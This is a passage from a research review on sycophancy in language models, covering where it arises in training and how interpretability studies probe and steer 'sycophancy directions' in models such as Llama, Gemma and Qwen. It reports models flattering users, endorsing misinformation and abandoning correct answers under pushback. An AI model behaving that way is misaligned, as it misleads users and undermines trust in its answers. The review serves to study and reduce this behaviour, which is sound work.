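Sycophancy that appears after SFT may still have originated in preference training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that much of the SFT data in these recipes came from AI models that had already gone through preference training. A new model could learn their sycophancy by imitation, before any preference training of its own.

SmolLM3's SFT data, for instance, include several sets of responses from Qwen3-32B, the more sycophantic of the two teachers in Blank and colleagues' main experiment. The same objection applies to Sun and colleagues' training runs, because their SFT examples come largely from collections of ChatGPT responses.

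Older evidence is mixed on how much this inheritance matters. OpenAI's model tuned only on human-written examples stayed close to neutral on opinions, while text-davinci-002, whose examples included highly rated model responses, agreed almost every time. But the two models also differed in their base models and other training data. Google's instruction tuning of PaLM relied mainly on existing collections of language tasks, not on conversations with preference-trained assistants, yet it still increased agreement. Inheritance therefore probably does not fully explain what happens at SFT.

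A cleaner test would use SFT to train two copies of a base model on the same prompts. One copy would learn from responses that people wrote without help from AI, and the other from responses by a preference-trained assistant. If only the second copy became sycophantic, the assistant's preference training would be the likely source. The two sets of responses would need to match in tone and length, since human-written answers may be shorter and less warm.

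### What these recipes leave untested

The three models that Yang and colleagues followed have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and their developers used DPO or a close variant for preference training. DPO trains a model on a fixed set of response pairs, whereas in reinforcement learning against a reward model, the model can produce sycophantic responses that no fixed dataset contains and be rewarded for them. Sharma and colleagues found that some forms of sycophancy increased during this kind of training in Claude 2. The small effects of DPO in open models are therefore weak evidence about larger commercial models trained with reinforcement learning.

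Most of the preference data in these recipes also did not come from human raters. GPT models judged the pairs for Tülu 3 and for part of OLMo 3's data. Other pairs for OLMo 3, and one of SmolLM3's two preference sets, contrast responses from a large and a small Qwen3 model. Models trained with these recipes can show how much sycophancy a typical open recipe adds during preference training, but they provide much less evidence about what would happen if developers trained on thumbs-up ratings from people who enjoy agreement.

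### Present before, and amplified later

Yang and colleagues ask how much of a model's sycophancy exists before preference training, while Blank and colleagues ask how much preference training changes it. Both amounts can be large. In Blank and colleagues' test, OLMo-3-7B's rate of retreat before DPO was about a third of its rate afterward.

Earlier training can also make it easier for later training to amplify a behavior. If a base model rarely produces comforting responses, there are few for a reward to reinforce. Once SFT has made them common, even a modest reward for them can noticeably increase their frequency, but if they are already almost universal, the score stays flat.

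An unchanged score after preference training therefore does not show that the preference data are neutral about sycophancy. SmolLM3 agreed with users' opinions 91.8% of the time both after SFT and after APO. Its developers might have lowered that figure by using different preference data for APO, just as swapping the labels nearly eliminated OLMo-3-7B's tendency to back down under pushback.

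## Finding and testing a sycophancy direction inside a model

Scores at each training stage show when a model becomes more sycophantic, but not what inside it produces the behavior. To find out, interpretability researchers usually look for a sycophancy direction in the model's activations and test it by steering.

### Two ways to find a direction

The simpler way is to compare averages. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023, cited in later papers as Rimsky et al.) starts from pairs of texts that differ only in the behavior of interest. For sycophancy, it uses the politics and NLP questions from Perez and colleagues. One copy of each question ends with the letter of the answer that suits the user, and the second ends with the other letter.

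The researchers record the residual stream at that final letter, in one layer L, and average the differences over the whole dataset D:

v = (1/|D|) × Σ [a_L(p, c₊) − a_L(p, c₋)]

Here p is a question, c₊ is the letter of the sycophantic answer, c₋ is the other letter and a_L is the activation at layer L. Whatever the two copies share, such as the topic, cancels out. The difference between the letters A and B also cancels out if each is the sycophantic answer about equally often.

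To steer the model, they add a multiple of v to the activation h at every position after the user's prompt:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α should make the reply more sycophantic and a negative α less so. The whole procedure is called *contrastive activation addition*, or CAA. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that CAA makes the same change however much of the behavior is already present. Suppose, in an invented example, that two prompts produce activations at 1 and 4 along the direction. Subtracting 3 moves them to −2 and 1, so the first overshoots zero and the second ends where the first began. α alone therefore does not determine how sycophantic a reply will be.

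The other way is to train a linear probe, which estimates the probability that an activation comes from a sycophantic case:

P(sycophantic | h) = σ(w · h + b)

Training chooses the weights w and the constant b, and σ is the sigmoid function. The weights form a vector that points from the candid side of the probe's boundary to the sycophantic side. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, steer with it as follows:

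h′ = h + α × s × w / ‖w‖

Dividing w by its length keeps only its direction, and s is a scaling factor. Probes have the advantage that their accuracy suggests where to intervene before anyone steers the model.

The mean difference and a trained probe can give different directions, and the one that classifies more accurately is not always better for steering. For example, if activations had only two entries, the first could be the model's deference plus some topic-dependent noise, and the second the noise alone. Sycophantic and candid cases differ on average only in the first entry, so the mean difference points along it. A probe can classify more accurately by using weights of 1 and −1, which subtract the second entry from the first and remove the noise. But adding those weights to an activation to steer the model also lowers the second entry, which has nothing to do with deference, and the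 result is unlike any activation from a real exchange.

### Early results on Llama 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet

The first results come from models several generations old and are now mainly of historical interest. Panickssery and colleagues tested CAA on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2, which Meta had tuned with RLHF. In one example, a user suggests eating only dessert at every meal. Adding twice the sycophancy vector at layer 13 makes the 7B model call this a great idea, while subtracting the same amount makes it explain that desserts are high in sugar and fat.

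The table shows average results for sycophancy. The multiple-choice figures are the probability the model assigned to the sycophantic answer on 50 held-out questions. GPT-4 scored the open-ended replies on a ten-point scale. The last row gives the probability of the correct answer on a version of the MMLU knowledge test with two options per question.

| Test | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
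|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, 13B | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Open-ended replies, 7B | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |
| MMLU, 13B | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

On the multiple-choice questions, adding the vector did not make the 13B model more sycophantic, whether the system prompt encouraged sycophancy, discouraged it, or was absent. Panickssery and colleagues write that CAA consistently steered all seven behaviors they studied, but these results do not support that for sycophancy. It was the only one of the seven that did not rise when they added its vector without a system prompt. Steering at layer 13 may have weakened the effect, since the best layer for this model was usually 14 or 15.

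Steering both raised and lowered sycophancy in open-ended replies, although the 7B model's average score was only 0.58 to begin with, so there was little sycophancy to remove. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the same model to choose the sycophantic letters, it learned to do so, but its open-ended score fell to zero. The vector evidently affected something more general than the choice of a letter.

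Subtracting the sycophancy vector, the change a developer would want, lowered the model's MMLU score from 0.63 to 0.58. Guessing between two options gives 0.50, so the model lost more than a third of its margin above chance, though the paper describes the harm to other abilities as minimal. Subtracting the vector also slightly improved the model's results on TruthfulQA.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) found sycophancy-related features without starting from labeled pairs. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, they trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet and searched the features the autoencoders learned. In a post on the paper, Willison quotes three that the team connected with sycophancy: one for empathy of the "yeah, me too" kind, one for sycophantic praise and one for sarcastic praise.

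The team tested the praise feature by clamping it, which means fixing its activation at a chosen value. According to United Nations University's *Unveiling the Mind of Claude 3 Sonnet*, they set it to five times its normal level, and the model responded with exaggerated praise. The experiment shows that the feature can produce flattery when forced far above its usual range, but not whether it also produces the milder flattery of ordinary conversations.

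### Easy to read, harder to steer

Genadi and colleagues studied how Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B back down when a user challenges their answers. In each exchange, the model answers a TruthfulQA question, the user replies, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and the model answers again. The researchers trained probes on exchanges in which the model gave up a correct answer and others in which it kept one.

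They placed probes on the residual stream, the individual attention heads, and the outputs of the MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks, which process each token position separately. In Gemma, probe accuracy was already high in the early layers and reached 99.6% in the residual stream at layer 15 and 97.3% in the MLP outputs at about layer 10. Most attention heads carried little of this information, but a few in the middle layers carried a lot. This concentration distinguishes the heads, since the residual stream also carries the information almost perfectly.

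The researchers then steered each part away from sycophancy. They chose the attention heads with the most accurate probes. The table shows the percentage of initially correct answers that the model abandoned after the user challenged them.

| Intervention | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| System prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1 | 42.7 |
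| Attention heads, probe direction | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| MLP outputs, random direction | 42.6 | 44.7 |
| MLP outputs, probe direction | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Residual stream, probe direction | 41.2 | 44.2 |

The random directions are an essential control. Steering Llama's MLP outputs with the probe direction reduced the rate by about 7 points, but a random direction in the same place did just as well, so the reduction did not depend on what the probe had learned. The probe direction clearly beat a random one only in the attention heads.

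That result is stronger for Llama than for Gemma. The reported percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, about a fifth of TruthfulQA. If that was the test set, steering the heads reduced Llama's reversals from 44 of 85 correct answers to 21 of 84, but Gemma's only from 35 of 86 to 31 of 90, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Llama's reversal rate fell much less on other question sets, from 63.9% to 58.8% on MMLU and from 53.4% to 46.7% on ARC, a set of science questions. Gemma's rate fell from 52.0% to 44.4% on MMLU, slightly more than on TruthfulQA, but only from 52.4% to 51.5% on ARC.

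Varying the steering strength gave further evidence that sycophancy can be steered through the attention heads. At strengths between −10 and 10, stronger negative steering of Gemma's heads generally reduced reversals, and positive steering increased them. Steering the residual stream or MLP outputs had no such regular effect. Steering four of Llama's MLP layers at once lowered the accuracy of its first answers, before any pushback, from 51.8% to 41.5%. This kind of steering also often made the text repetitive or incoherent.

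The heads may matter because they move information between token positions. The 32 heads with the most accurate probes attended mainly to the user's objection and the model's own apology, while the 32 with the least accurate probes spread their attention across the whole exchange. Genadi and colleagues treat this as a correlation and do not claim that it fully explains the model's decision.

They also compared their direction with a "truthful" direction from earlier work, which separates true answers from false ones. The average cosine similarity between the two was −0.22. If resisting the user were the same thing as truthfulness, it would be close to −1, meaning the directions were nearly opposite. Steering Gemma toward truth made its answers more accurate but barely changed how often it abandoned correct ones.

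### A direction that disappeared on new questions

In September 2026, Aamir and Bin Adil reached a much more skeptical conclusion in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*. They tried to predict from a model's activations whether it was about to give in. The two models they used, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in 41.8% and 43.1% of exchanges, respectively.

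Each model answered trivia questions from TriviaQA and then faced four kinds of pushback: bare doubt, a claim of expertise, an emotional appeal, and a report that everyone else disagreed. An AI judge decided which answer the model settled on. Searching the reply for the correct answer would count "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" as correct when the answer was Mars. With such searches, the measured rate of giving in was 18 points too low for Qwen and 24 points too low for Llama.

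Aamir and Bin Adil recorded the residual stream in every layer at the last token before the second answer. They computed a direction as the mean difference between exchanges in which the model gave in and exchanges in which it held firm, comparing only exchanges about the same question. They then used AUC, where chance is 0.5, to measure how well this direction ranked one kind of exchange above the other.

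A pilot with Qwen seemed to succeed, but the result may reflect overfitting. On 52 exchanges, the direction had an AUC of 0.81, with values between 0.7 and 0.8 in every layer. However, the direction was tested on the same exchanges used to compute it, and each activation had 1,536 entries, about 30 for every exchange. With so many entries, a mean difference will separate almost any two groups of examples it was computed from, even if the labels are random.

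The researchers therefore held out whole questions, computing the direction from the other questions and testing it on exchanges about the held-out ones. Holding out single exchanges would not have been enough, since the four exchanges about one question share most of their text. On held-out questions, the pilot's AUC fell to 0.53.

The main test had two controls. The first repeated the analysis 20 times with the labels shuffled within each question, which showed how high the AUC could go when the labels meant nothing. The second applied the same method to a difference that was certain to exist, between prompts with and without pushback. Under criteria set before the test, a usable direction needed an AUC of at least 0.70 that was also more than two standard deviations above the shuffled average.

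| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC on the examples used to find the direction | 0.623 | 0.708 |
| AUC on held-out questions, best layer | 0.582 | 0.548 |
| Threshold from shuffled labels | 0.574 | 0.581 |
| AUC for presence of pushback, held-out questions | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Qwen's direction barely passed the shuffled-label test and fell far short of 0.70. Llama's direction met neither condition. Aamir and Bin Adil had planned to remove the direction from the model only if it met both conditions, so they did not run that experiment.

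Even Qwen's narrow pass is weak evidence. The 0.582 came from the best of 28 layers, while the shuffled runs averaged 0.504, about what one would expect from a single layer chosen in advance. The result may also partly reflect the wording of the pushback. The models always gave the same reply to the same prompt, so two exchanges about one question could end differently only if the user pushed back in different words. Qwen gave in to bare doubt 50% of the time and to an emotional appeal 38%, so a direction that only tracked the wording would have had some success.

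The presence-of-pushback control shows that the method can detect an obvious difference, but it doesn't show whether the method could detect a subtle one. The shuffled labels are more informative on this point, because an AUC of about 0.62 to 0.65 would have been comfortably above the threshold they set. The method would therefore probably have detected a direction that worked moderately well at this position.

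### Why the two studies disagree

The probes had very different tasks, which may explain why one reached an accuracy of 99.6% and the other an AUC of only 0.58. The contrasting exchanges that Genadi and colleagues show include the model's second answer, with phrases such as "My apologies". A probe applied to activations at or after those words can succeed by detecting a retraction the model has already written. Aamir and Bin Adil had to predict the retraction before the model wrote anything.

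The model may also settle on its answer after the last token of the prompt, in which case the activation at that token may not reveal which answer it will give. In several of the examples from Genadi and colleagues, Gemma apologizes both with and without steering, and only the answer after the apology changes. When the question is whether *T. rex* lived closer in time to *Stegosaurus* or to humans, the steered response still describes the user as "absolutely correct" to question the model, then repeats the model's correct answer.

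The studies also used models of different sizes and different sets of questions, but each found the residual stream a poor place to steer this behavior with a simple direction. Aamir and Bin Adil did not examine individual attention heads and explicitly leave open whether a direction exists there or in larger models. Their protocol would be easy to apply to the heads that worked best in Llama 3.2 3B, with probes restricted to the text before the second answer.

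### Replacing the single direction

Two other 2026 methods try to improve on a single average direction. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (Bohacek, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses examples with different degrees of sycophancy. A model rewrites a neutral reply three times, making it more sycophantic each time, then starts again from the neutral reply and makes it less sycophantic three times. A sparse autoencoder splits the activations for all seven versions into features. The method keeps a feature only if its average activation never falls from one step to the next on one side of the neutral reply.

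On Llama 3.1 8B, a classifier using these features distinguished sycophantic, neutral and rejecting replies with 98.3% accuracy, and did at least as well on three new kinds of scenario. The best classifier built from ordinary contrastive pairs matched it on familiar scenarios, but its accuracy fell to between 90.0% and 96.7% on the new ones.

The steering results are less clear. The researchers set the selected features to zero and scored replies to 50 prompts on three of *ELEPHANT*'s measures, where a lower score means less sycophancy. The steered model scored 0.33, which matched the better of two system prompts and was lower than the 0.45 and 0.47 for contrastive features. But 0.33 was the best result from ten versions of the method, whose scores ranged up to 0.48, and the comparison includes no average for the unsteered model.

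Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, replace the single direction with 100 or 150 of them. They compute the activation differences for 200 pairs of sycophantic and honest prompts and subtract the average difference, μ. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the directions in which the remaining differences vary most. The method splits each activation h, after subtracting μ, into a part z inside this set of directions and a remainder r, and rescales both:

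h′ = μ + β²z + βr

At β = 1, nothing changes. At β = 1.5, the part inside the set grows by a factor of 2.25 and the rest by 1.5. Across three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and three datasets, raising β generally made the models more honest. The rank correlation between β and honesty averaged 0.92, where 1 would mean that honesty never fell as β rose. For CAA, the corresponding figure was −0.12.

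It is not obvious why this works. Before PCA begins, subtracting μ removes the average difference between sycophantic and honest prompts, which is exactly what CAA uses. The method also enlarges activations without pushing them toward either honesty or sycophancy. Chen and colleagues describe the effect but make no claim about the mechanism. Their ablations vary the layer, the number of directions and the scaling, but do not include a random set of directions of the same size, which would test whether the chosen directions have anything to do with sycophancy.

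### What else a direction should pass

Held-out questions and random directions rule out some false successes, and reversing the sign of the steering vector can expose others. When Chen and colleagues applied CAA to Gemma 2 9B on math questions, sycophantic answers fell from 57.1% to 18.6% at the strongest setting they show, and also to 18.6% when they reversed the sign. On a set of claims about language tasks, both signs made the model less honest. If steering in opposite directions has the same effect, the intervention is probably disrupting the model rather than controlling its sycophancy.

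Researchers also need to count replies that are neither honest nor sycophantic, because a model that produces nonsense will also have a low sycophancy rate. In one of the ablations by Chen and colleagues, the rates of honest and sycophantic replies both fell almost to zero in some cases. If the study reported only the sycophancy rate, those cases would look like excellent results.

Multiple-choice tests can hide this kind of damage, so a direction should also work in open-ended text. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern on two open-ended tests, but with only 30 examples per setting. It also helps to read the replies. In an example of successful steering from Bohacek and colleagues, the user asks the model to choose between options A and B, and the steered model answers that it is "more like C". The scoring detected no sycophancy, but the model had not properly answered the question.

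Steering should not make a model reject valid corrections. Fein and colleagues found that deleting an agreement direction from a reward model could also make it less willing to accept correct suggestions from users. CAA has a similar risk because its sycophancy pairs come from questions of opinion and don't separate agreement with a mistaken user from agreement with a correct one.

Judging by the accuracy figures from Genadi and colleagues, steering the heads did not simply make the models stubborn. Assuming again that there were 164 questions, the unsteered Llama corrected about 20 of its 79 wrong first answers after the user expressed doubt, and the steered Llama corrected about 18 of 80. Gemma corrected about 19 of 78 without steering and about 29 of 74 with it. But the user in this test never supplies the right answer, so it does not show how a steered model would respond to a specific,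 correct objection.

### Readable does not mean used

A probe can succeed by using information that is present in the activations even if the model does not use it to choose its answer. In the control from Aamir and Bin Adil, for example, their method detected perfectly whether a user had pushed back, but the same activations barely predicted whether the model would give in. A model has to represent the words in its prompt, so a probe can often detect an objection, an apology or a change of answer without finding what causes the model to give in.

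Steering can also fail when the model does use the information. The probe's direction may differ from the one the model uses, as in the example with two entries, or later layers may compensate for the change. Genadi and colleagues showed that steering along their MLP directions worked poorly, but the MLP blocks may still play a part in sycophancy.

Successful steering also doesn't prove that a direction represents sycophancy, because it may work by changing a broader trait. For example, a model that becomes less agreeable in general will give in less often. Aamir and Bin Adil cite a 2026 study in which Kelkar and colleagues steered models toward doubtful or skeptical personas. This achieved 68–98% of CAA's reduction in sycophancy, even though the persona directions were largely independent of the sycophancy direction.

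Zeroing the features that Bohacek and colleagues selected may similarly reduce sycophancy by making the model less eager to please in general. The features' automatic descriptions include formal greetings, grandiose claims in role-play and characters who behave submissively, and the features' combined activation rose with several qualities related to sycophancy, including politeness.

To separate these explanations, researchers have to measure more than sycophancy. If a direction works through general agreeableness, steering against it should also make the model less warm when the user has stated no opinion and less willing to accept reasonable requests. If the direction is specific to deference, those behaviors should stay much the same while the model stops endorsing mistakes. To learn whether a model normally uses the direction, researchers can take its value from a conversation where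 the model gave in and insert it into one where the model held firm. This keeps the value along that direction within the range that real conversations produce, unlike clamping a feature at five times its normal level.

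## Whether sycophancy is one internal feature or several

Most steering studies take their examples from one form of sycophancy, such as backing down under pushback, and label the resulting direction "sycophancy". The label is accurate only if the model uses the same direction when it flatters users or endorses their opinions. Otherwise, steering against it may stop one form and leave the others.

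### How to test for separate features

To test whether sycophancy is one feature or several, interpretability researchers usually extract a direction for each form of sycophancy and compare the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. They then steer along each direction in turn and measure every form. If steering along each direction changes only the form it was extracted for, the model can produce the forms separately. Psychologists use similar reasoning when they treat two abilities as distinct because some patients lose only the first and others lose only the second.

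The steering step is necessary because the angle between two vectors is weak evidence on its own. Suppose adding a vector v to the activations changes the model's tendency to agree by g · v, where g describes how sensitive the later layers are to each entry of v. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but if g is (1, 1), both raise agreement by the same amount through the same later computation.

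### Agreement and praise

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* compares sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise with genuine agreement, in which the model endorses a true claim. It uses nine sets of simple statements about arithmetic, cities, Spanish vocabulary and general facts. The user makes a true or false claim, and the reply repeats or contradicts it, with or without added praise. The direction for each behavior is a difference in mean activations, measured at the end of the reply.

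In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.99. The cosine fell to 0.07 by layer 25, though the two directions partly realigned after layer 30. The direction for praise had a cosine below 0.2 with both throughout. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

The researchers then steered three of the models. The table gives the average change across layers, in percentage points.

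| Model | Behavior steered | Change in that behavior | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
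| | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The two kinds of agreement may be less separate than the steering results suggest. The study uses only questions that the models answer correctly, so before steering they agreed with all the true claims and almost none of the false ones. The researchers then steered toward sycophantic agreement and away from genuine agreement. A single direction for agreement in general would also pass this test. Steering along it could add agreement only with false claims, because the models already agreed with every true one, and steering against it could remove agreement only with true claims.

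The geometry also has a simpler explanation. Suppose the model tracks whether a reply matches the user's claim, along a direction A, and whether the reply is true, along a perpendicular direction T. With equal numbers of the four possible replies, the direction for sycophantic agreement is A − T and the direction for genuine agreement is A + T. Their cosine is

(|A|² − |T|²) / (|A|² + |T|²)

In early layers, where the model may not yet have computed whether the reply is true, T is close to zero and the cosine is close to 1. The cosine falls to 0 once A and T are equally long. The two directions would therefore diverge as reported even if the model had no feature specific to sycophancy. The paper leaves open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty.

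A harder test used TruthfulQA questions from SycophancyEval. Qwen3-30B endorsed misinformation in 49.8% of its replies to these questions, so steering had room to raise or lower the rate. Steering against sycophantic agreement reduced it by 4.5 points and changed genuine agreement by only 0.2 points. Steering toward genuine agreement increased it by 2.9 points and also increased sycophantic agreement by 0.9 points. These effects are small, especially given a steering coefficient eight times as large as in the main experiment, but they are better evidence that the two kinds of agreement are separate.

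Results from SYCON-Bench, a set of conversations in which the user keeps pressing a false belief, were mixed. Steering toward sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 turns for steering toward genuine agreement. But both kinds of steering increased the number of times the model changed its position by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10 respectively.

The praise direction does not have the problem with starting rates, but the researchers wrote the praise into the replies. The activations therefore show how a model represents praise it reads, which may differ from what leads it to praise someone. To measure the effect of steering, they had the model complete a sentence beginning "you are" and classified the adjective it chose, which is quite different from measuring flattery in an ordinary answer.

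### Mistaken facts and stated opinions

Agreement itself may come in more than one kind. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compares cases where a model drops a factual correction with cases where it drops a neutral position and adopts the user's opinion. The researchers used GPT-5-mini to write 3,000 conversations of each kind. In each, the assistant disagrees with the user, and the user replies with a phrase such as "That's incorrect, and I'm sure of it." Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B then wrote the next reply. GPT-5 labeled the replies, and the researchers kept 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic examples of each kind for each model.

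They trained probes and built steering vectors on one kind of sycophancy, then tested them on the other. Probe results are AUC scores, and steering results are the largest change in the sycophancy rate, in percentage points.

| Test | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fact probe, on facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Fact probe, on opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion probe, on opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
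| Opinion probe, on facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Factual sycophancy, own vector | 68 | 22 |
| Factual sycophancy, other vector | 64 | 11 |
| Opinion sycophancy, own vector | 80 | 59 |
| Opinion sycophancy, other vector | 82 | 19 |
| Cosine between the vectors | 0.84 | −0.11 |

The vectors were almost interchangeable in Gemma, but in Llama each worked much better on its own kind of sycophancy. Since two models of similar size can differ this much, whether sycophancy is one feature may depend on the model.

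Wording could explain some of the difference. The researchers read the activations after the reply, which often opened with a phrase such as "You are absolutely right". A classifier that saw only the text of Gemma's replies did nearly as well as the probes, with AUCs of 0.97 on facts and 0.91 on opinions. For Llama it scored 0.88 and 0.84. If Gemma uses the same stock apology for facts and opinions while Llama varies its wording, their probes would transfer differently even if the same process made both models give in. Training the text classifier on facts and testing it on opinions would help check this. The objection applies less to the steering results because steering changed what the models did, although a vector that promotes a stock apology could raise both rates in Gemma.

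Treating factual and opinion sycophancy separately also helped somewhat in reducing them in Llama. A single vector built from both kinds of example lowered factual sycophancy to 11% and opinion sycophancy to 14% before too many replies became unclassifiable. With two vectors at separate strengths, the lowest rates were 9% and 7%. But two adjustable strengths give more settings to choose from, so some improvement would be likely even if the second vector added little.

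### Three reasons to give in

*Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) divides sycophancy by motive instead of topic. The first mode, passive affiliative, is agreeing out of warmth, to keep a relationship comfortable. The second, strategic ingratiation, is agreeing and flattering to win approval or advantage. The third, defensive conflict-avoidant, is giving in because disagreement feels risky. The researchers borrowed these motives from human psychology and do not claim that a model has them.

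Researchers described each motive to Gemma 2 9B as a character to play, then placed the character, along with a neutral one for comparison, in 948 situations involving social pressure, such as a manager seeking approval for misleading results. An AI judge reading the replies identified which of five characters had written each one only 57.8% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. Linear probes on the model's internal activations separated the motives perfectly from layer 14, the earliest layer tested.

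However, the researchers took the activations at the end of the prompt, so the probes could succeed by detecting which character description the model had just read. To rule this out, they wrote 60 scenarios without character descriptions, 20 for each mode. New probes classified these with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18, but they could succeed by detecting the situation rather than the mode of sycophancy. The warmth scenarios involved someone vulnerable, the ingratiation scenarios involved a chance of reward, and the conflict avoidance scenarios involved a hostile opponent.

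A better check is whether probes trained on the characters also work on the new scenarios. At layer 18 their accuracy was 35%, against 33% for chance. After the researchers standardized the two sets of activations separately, accuracy rose to 58% at layer 18 and 82% at layer 22. This suggests some common representation, though not the same one throughout.

The modes' average shifts in activation from the neutral character were also similar, with pairwise cosines of 0.63 to 0.87. Modes with such similar directions can still be easy to tell apart if each has a small, consistent difference. Some of the similarity came from the prompts, since all three descriptions include an instruction to change the model's stated position under social pressure.

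Jain and colleagues then looked for attention heads that affected only one mode. Of the 96 heads they ablated, 26 affected warmth substantially more than the other modes, but none was specific to ingratiation or conflict avoidance. Yet ingratiation had the most compact representation in the residual stream. Adding eight directions to the neutral character's activations reproduced 98% of the shift that ingratiation caused. A form of sycophancy can therefore have its own region of activation space while relying on heads that it shares with other forms. The ablations measured changes in the model's next-token predictions, so they do not show that removing a head would make the full reply less sycophantic.

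### Different vectors with similar effects

If one direction caused sycophancy, vectors perpendicular to it should have little effect. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) compares a CAA vector built from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers with vectors for the Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge roles. Other researchers had built these vectors for general roles, without sycophancy data. Each role vector is the difference between a model's average activations when it plays the role and when it acts as its usual assistant.

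The test used 300 philosophy questions in which the user states an opinion, with the answer options in both orders. For each vector, the table gives the change in the log-odds of the answer that agrees with the user and the percentage-point change in how often the model preferred that answer.

| Vector | Gemma 2 27B, log-odds | Gemma 2 27B, rate | Qwen 3 32B, log-odds | Qwen 3 32B, rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
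| CAA | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Random, at CAA's strength | −0.22 | −0.5 | −1.10 | −5.3 |

Aamir and Bin Adil's figure of 68–98% is the roles' average share of CAA's reduction in log-odds, with 68% for Gemma and 98% for Qwen. But when measured by agreement rates, the roles achieved about 103% of CAA's reduction on Gemma and 62% on Qwen. The Judge vector, for instance, greatly lowered Qwen's log-odds for agreeing answers but seldom changed which answer it ranked first.

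Qwen is also a poor test of whether the direction matters, because random vectors produced 56% of CAA's reduction in log-odds. Gemma gives clearer evidence, because its three role vectors had nonnegative cosines below 0.17 with the CAA vector. Since the CAA vector points toward sycophancy, anything the roles share with it should slightly increase agreement. The reduction must therefore come from the rest of each role vector.

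These results suggest that the CAA direction is not the sole cause of sycophancy, since the model's answers also depend on other directions. But Kelkar and colleagues caution that perpendicular vectors may still act through the same mechanism, as in the example with g. A more critical persona alone does not explain the effect either, because steering toward the Scientist and Contrarian roles reduced agreement in Gemma, while steering away from them reduced it in Qwen. General contrariness is also unlikely to explain the Skeptic and Judge results on Qwen, because with those vectors the model still answered correctly on all 16 true and false factual claims in a small test.

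### Sycophantic falsehoods and other falsehoods

A model that endorses a user's mistake also makes a false statement, so a probe for falsehood might detect sycophancy. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognize truth in definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Their examples of sycophancy were science questions where the model changed its answer to match a user who claimed expertise. They compared these with cases where the same user preferred a different answer but the model kept its original one.

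Probes trained on any of the five kinds worked well on the others, but their AUC on sycophantic falsehoods was only about 0.55. A probe trained on sycophantic falsehoods worked on new examples of them but poorly on the other kinds. One probe trained on all the data worked well on every kind. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have both general and specific truth directions, and that training a probe on one kind of example may not find the general one.

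Ordinary cosine similarity predicted this transfer only moderately well. Ying and colleagues got much better predictions from a version that takes into account how much the activations vary in each direction:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Here a and b are the probes' weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores. Suppose activations have two uncorrelated entries with variances of 100 and 1, and the probes have weights (1, 5) and (1, −5). The ordinary cosine is −0.92, which makes the probes look almost opposite, but their scores have a correlation of 0.6 because most of the variation is in the first entry, where their weights agree. Across pairs of datasets, this measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine. A low ordinary cosine between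 two sycophancy directions is therefore weak evidence that the model represents them separately.

The general direction may help detect sycophancy without controlling it. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering along most of the specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers to factual questions, while steering along the general direction reduced it. The researchers raise the possibility that a probe trained on all the data combines several separate features into one useful score.

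It is also unclear whether the model represented its sycophantic answers as false. A user's claim to have a PhD in mathematics is some evidence about the answer to a mathematics question, so the model may have changed its estimate of the right answer. If so, a truth probe would have no falsehood to detect. But this explanation has to account for why probes trained on the other truth types, excluding ethics, had an AUC of 0.74 on sycophantic falsehoods in the base versions of the 8B and 70B models, but only 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions.

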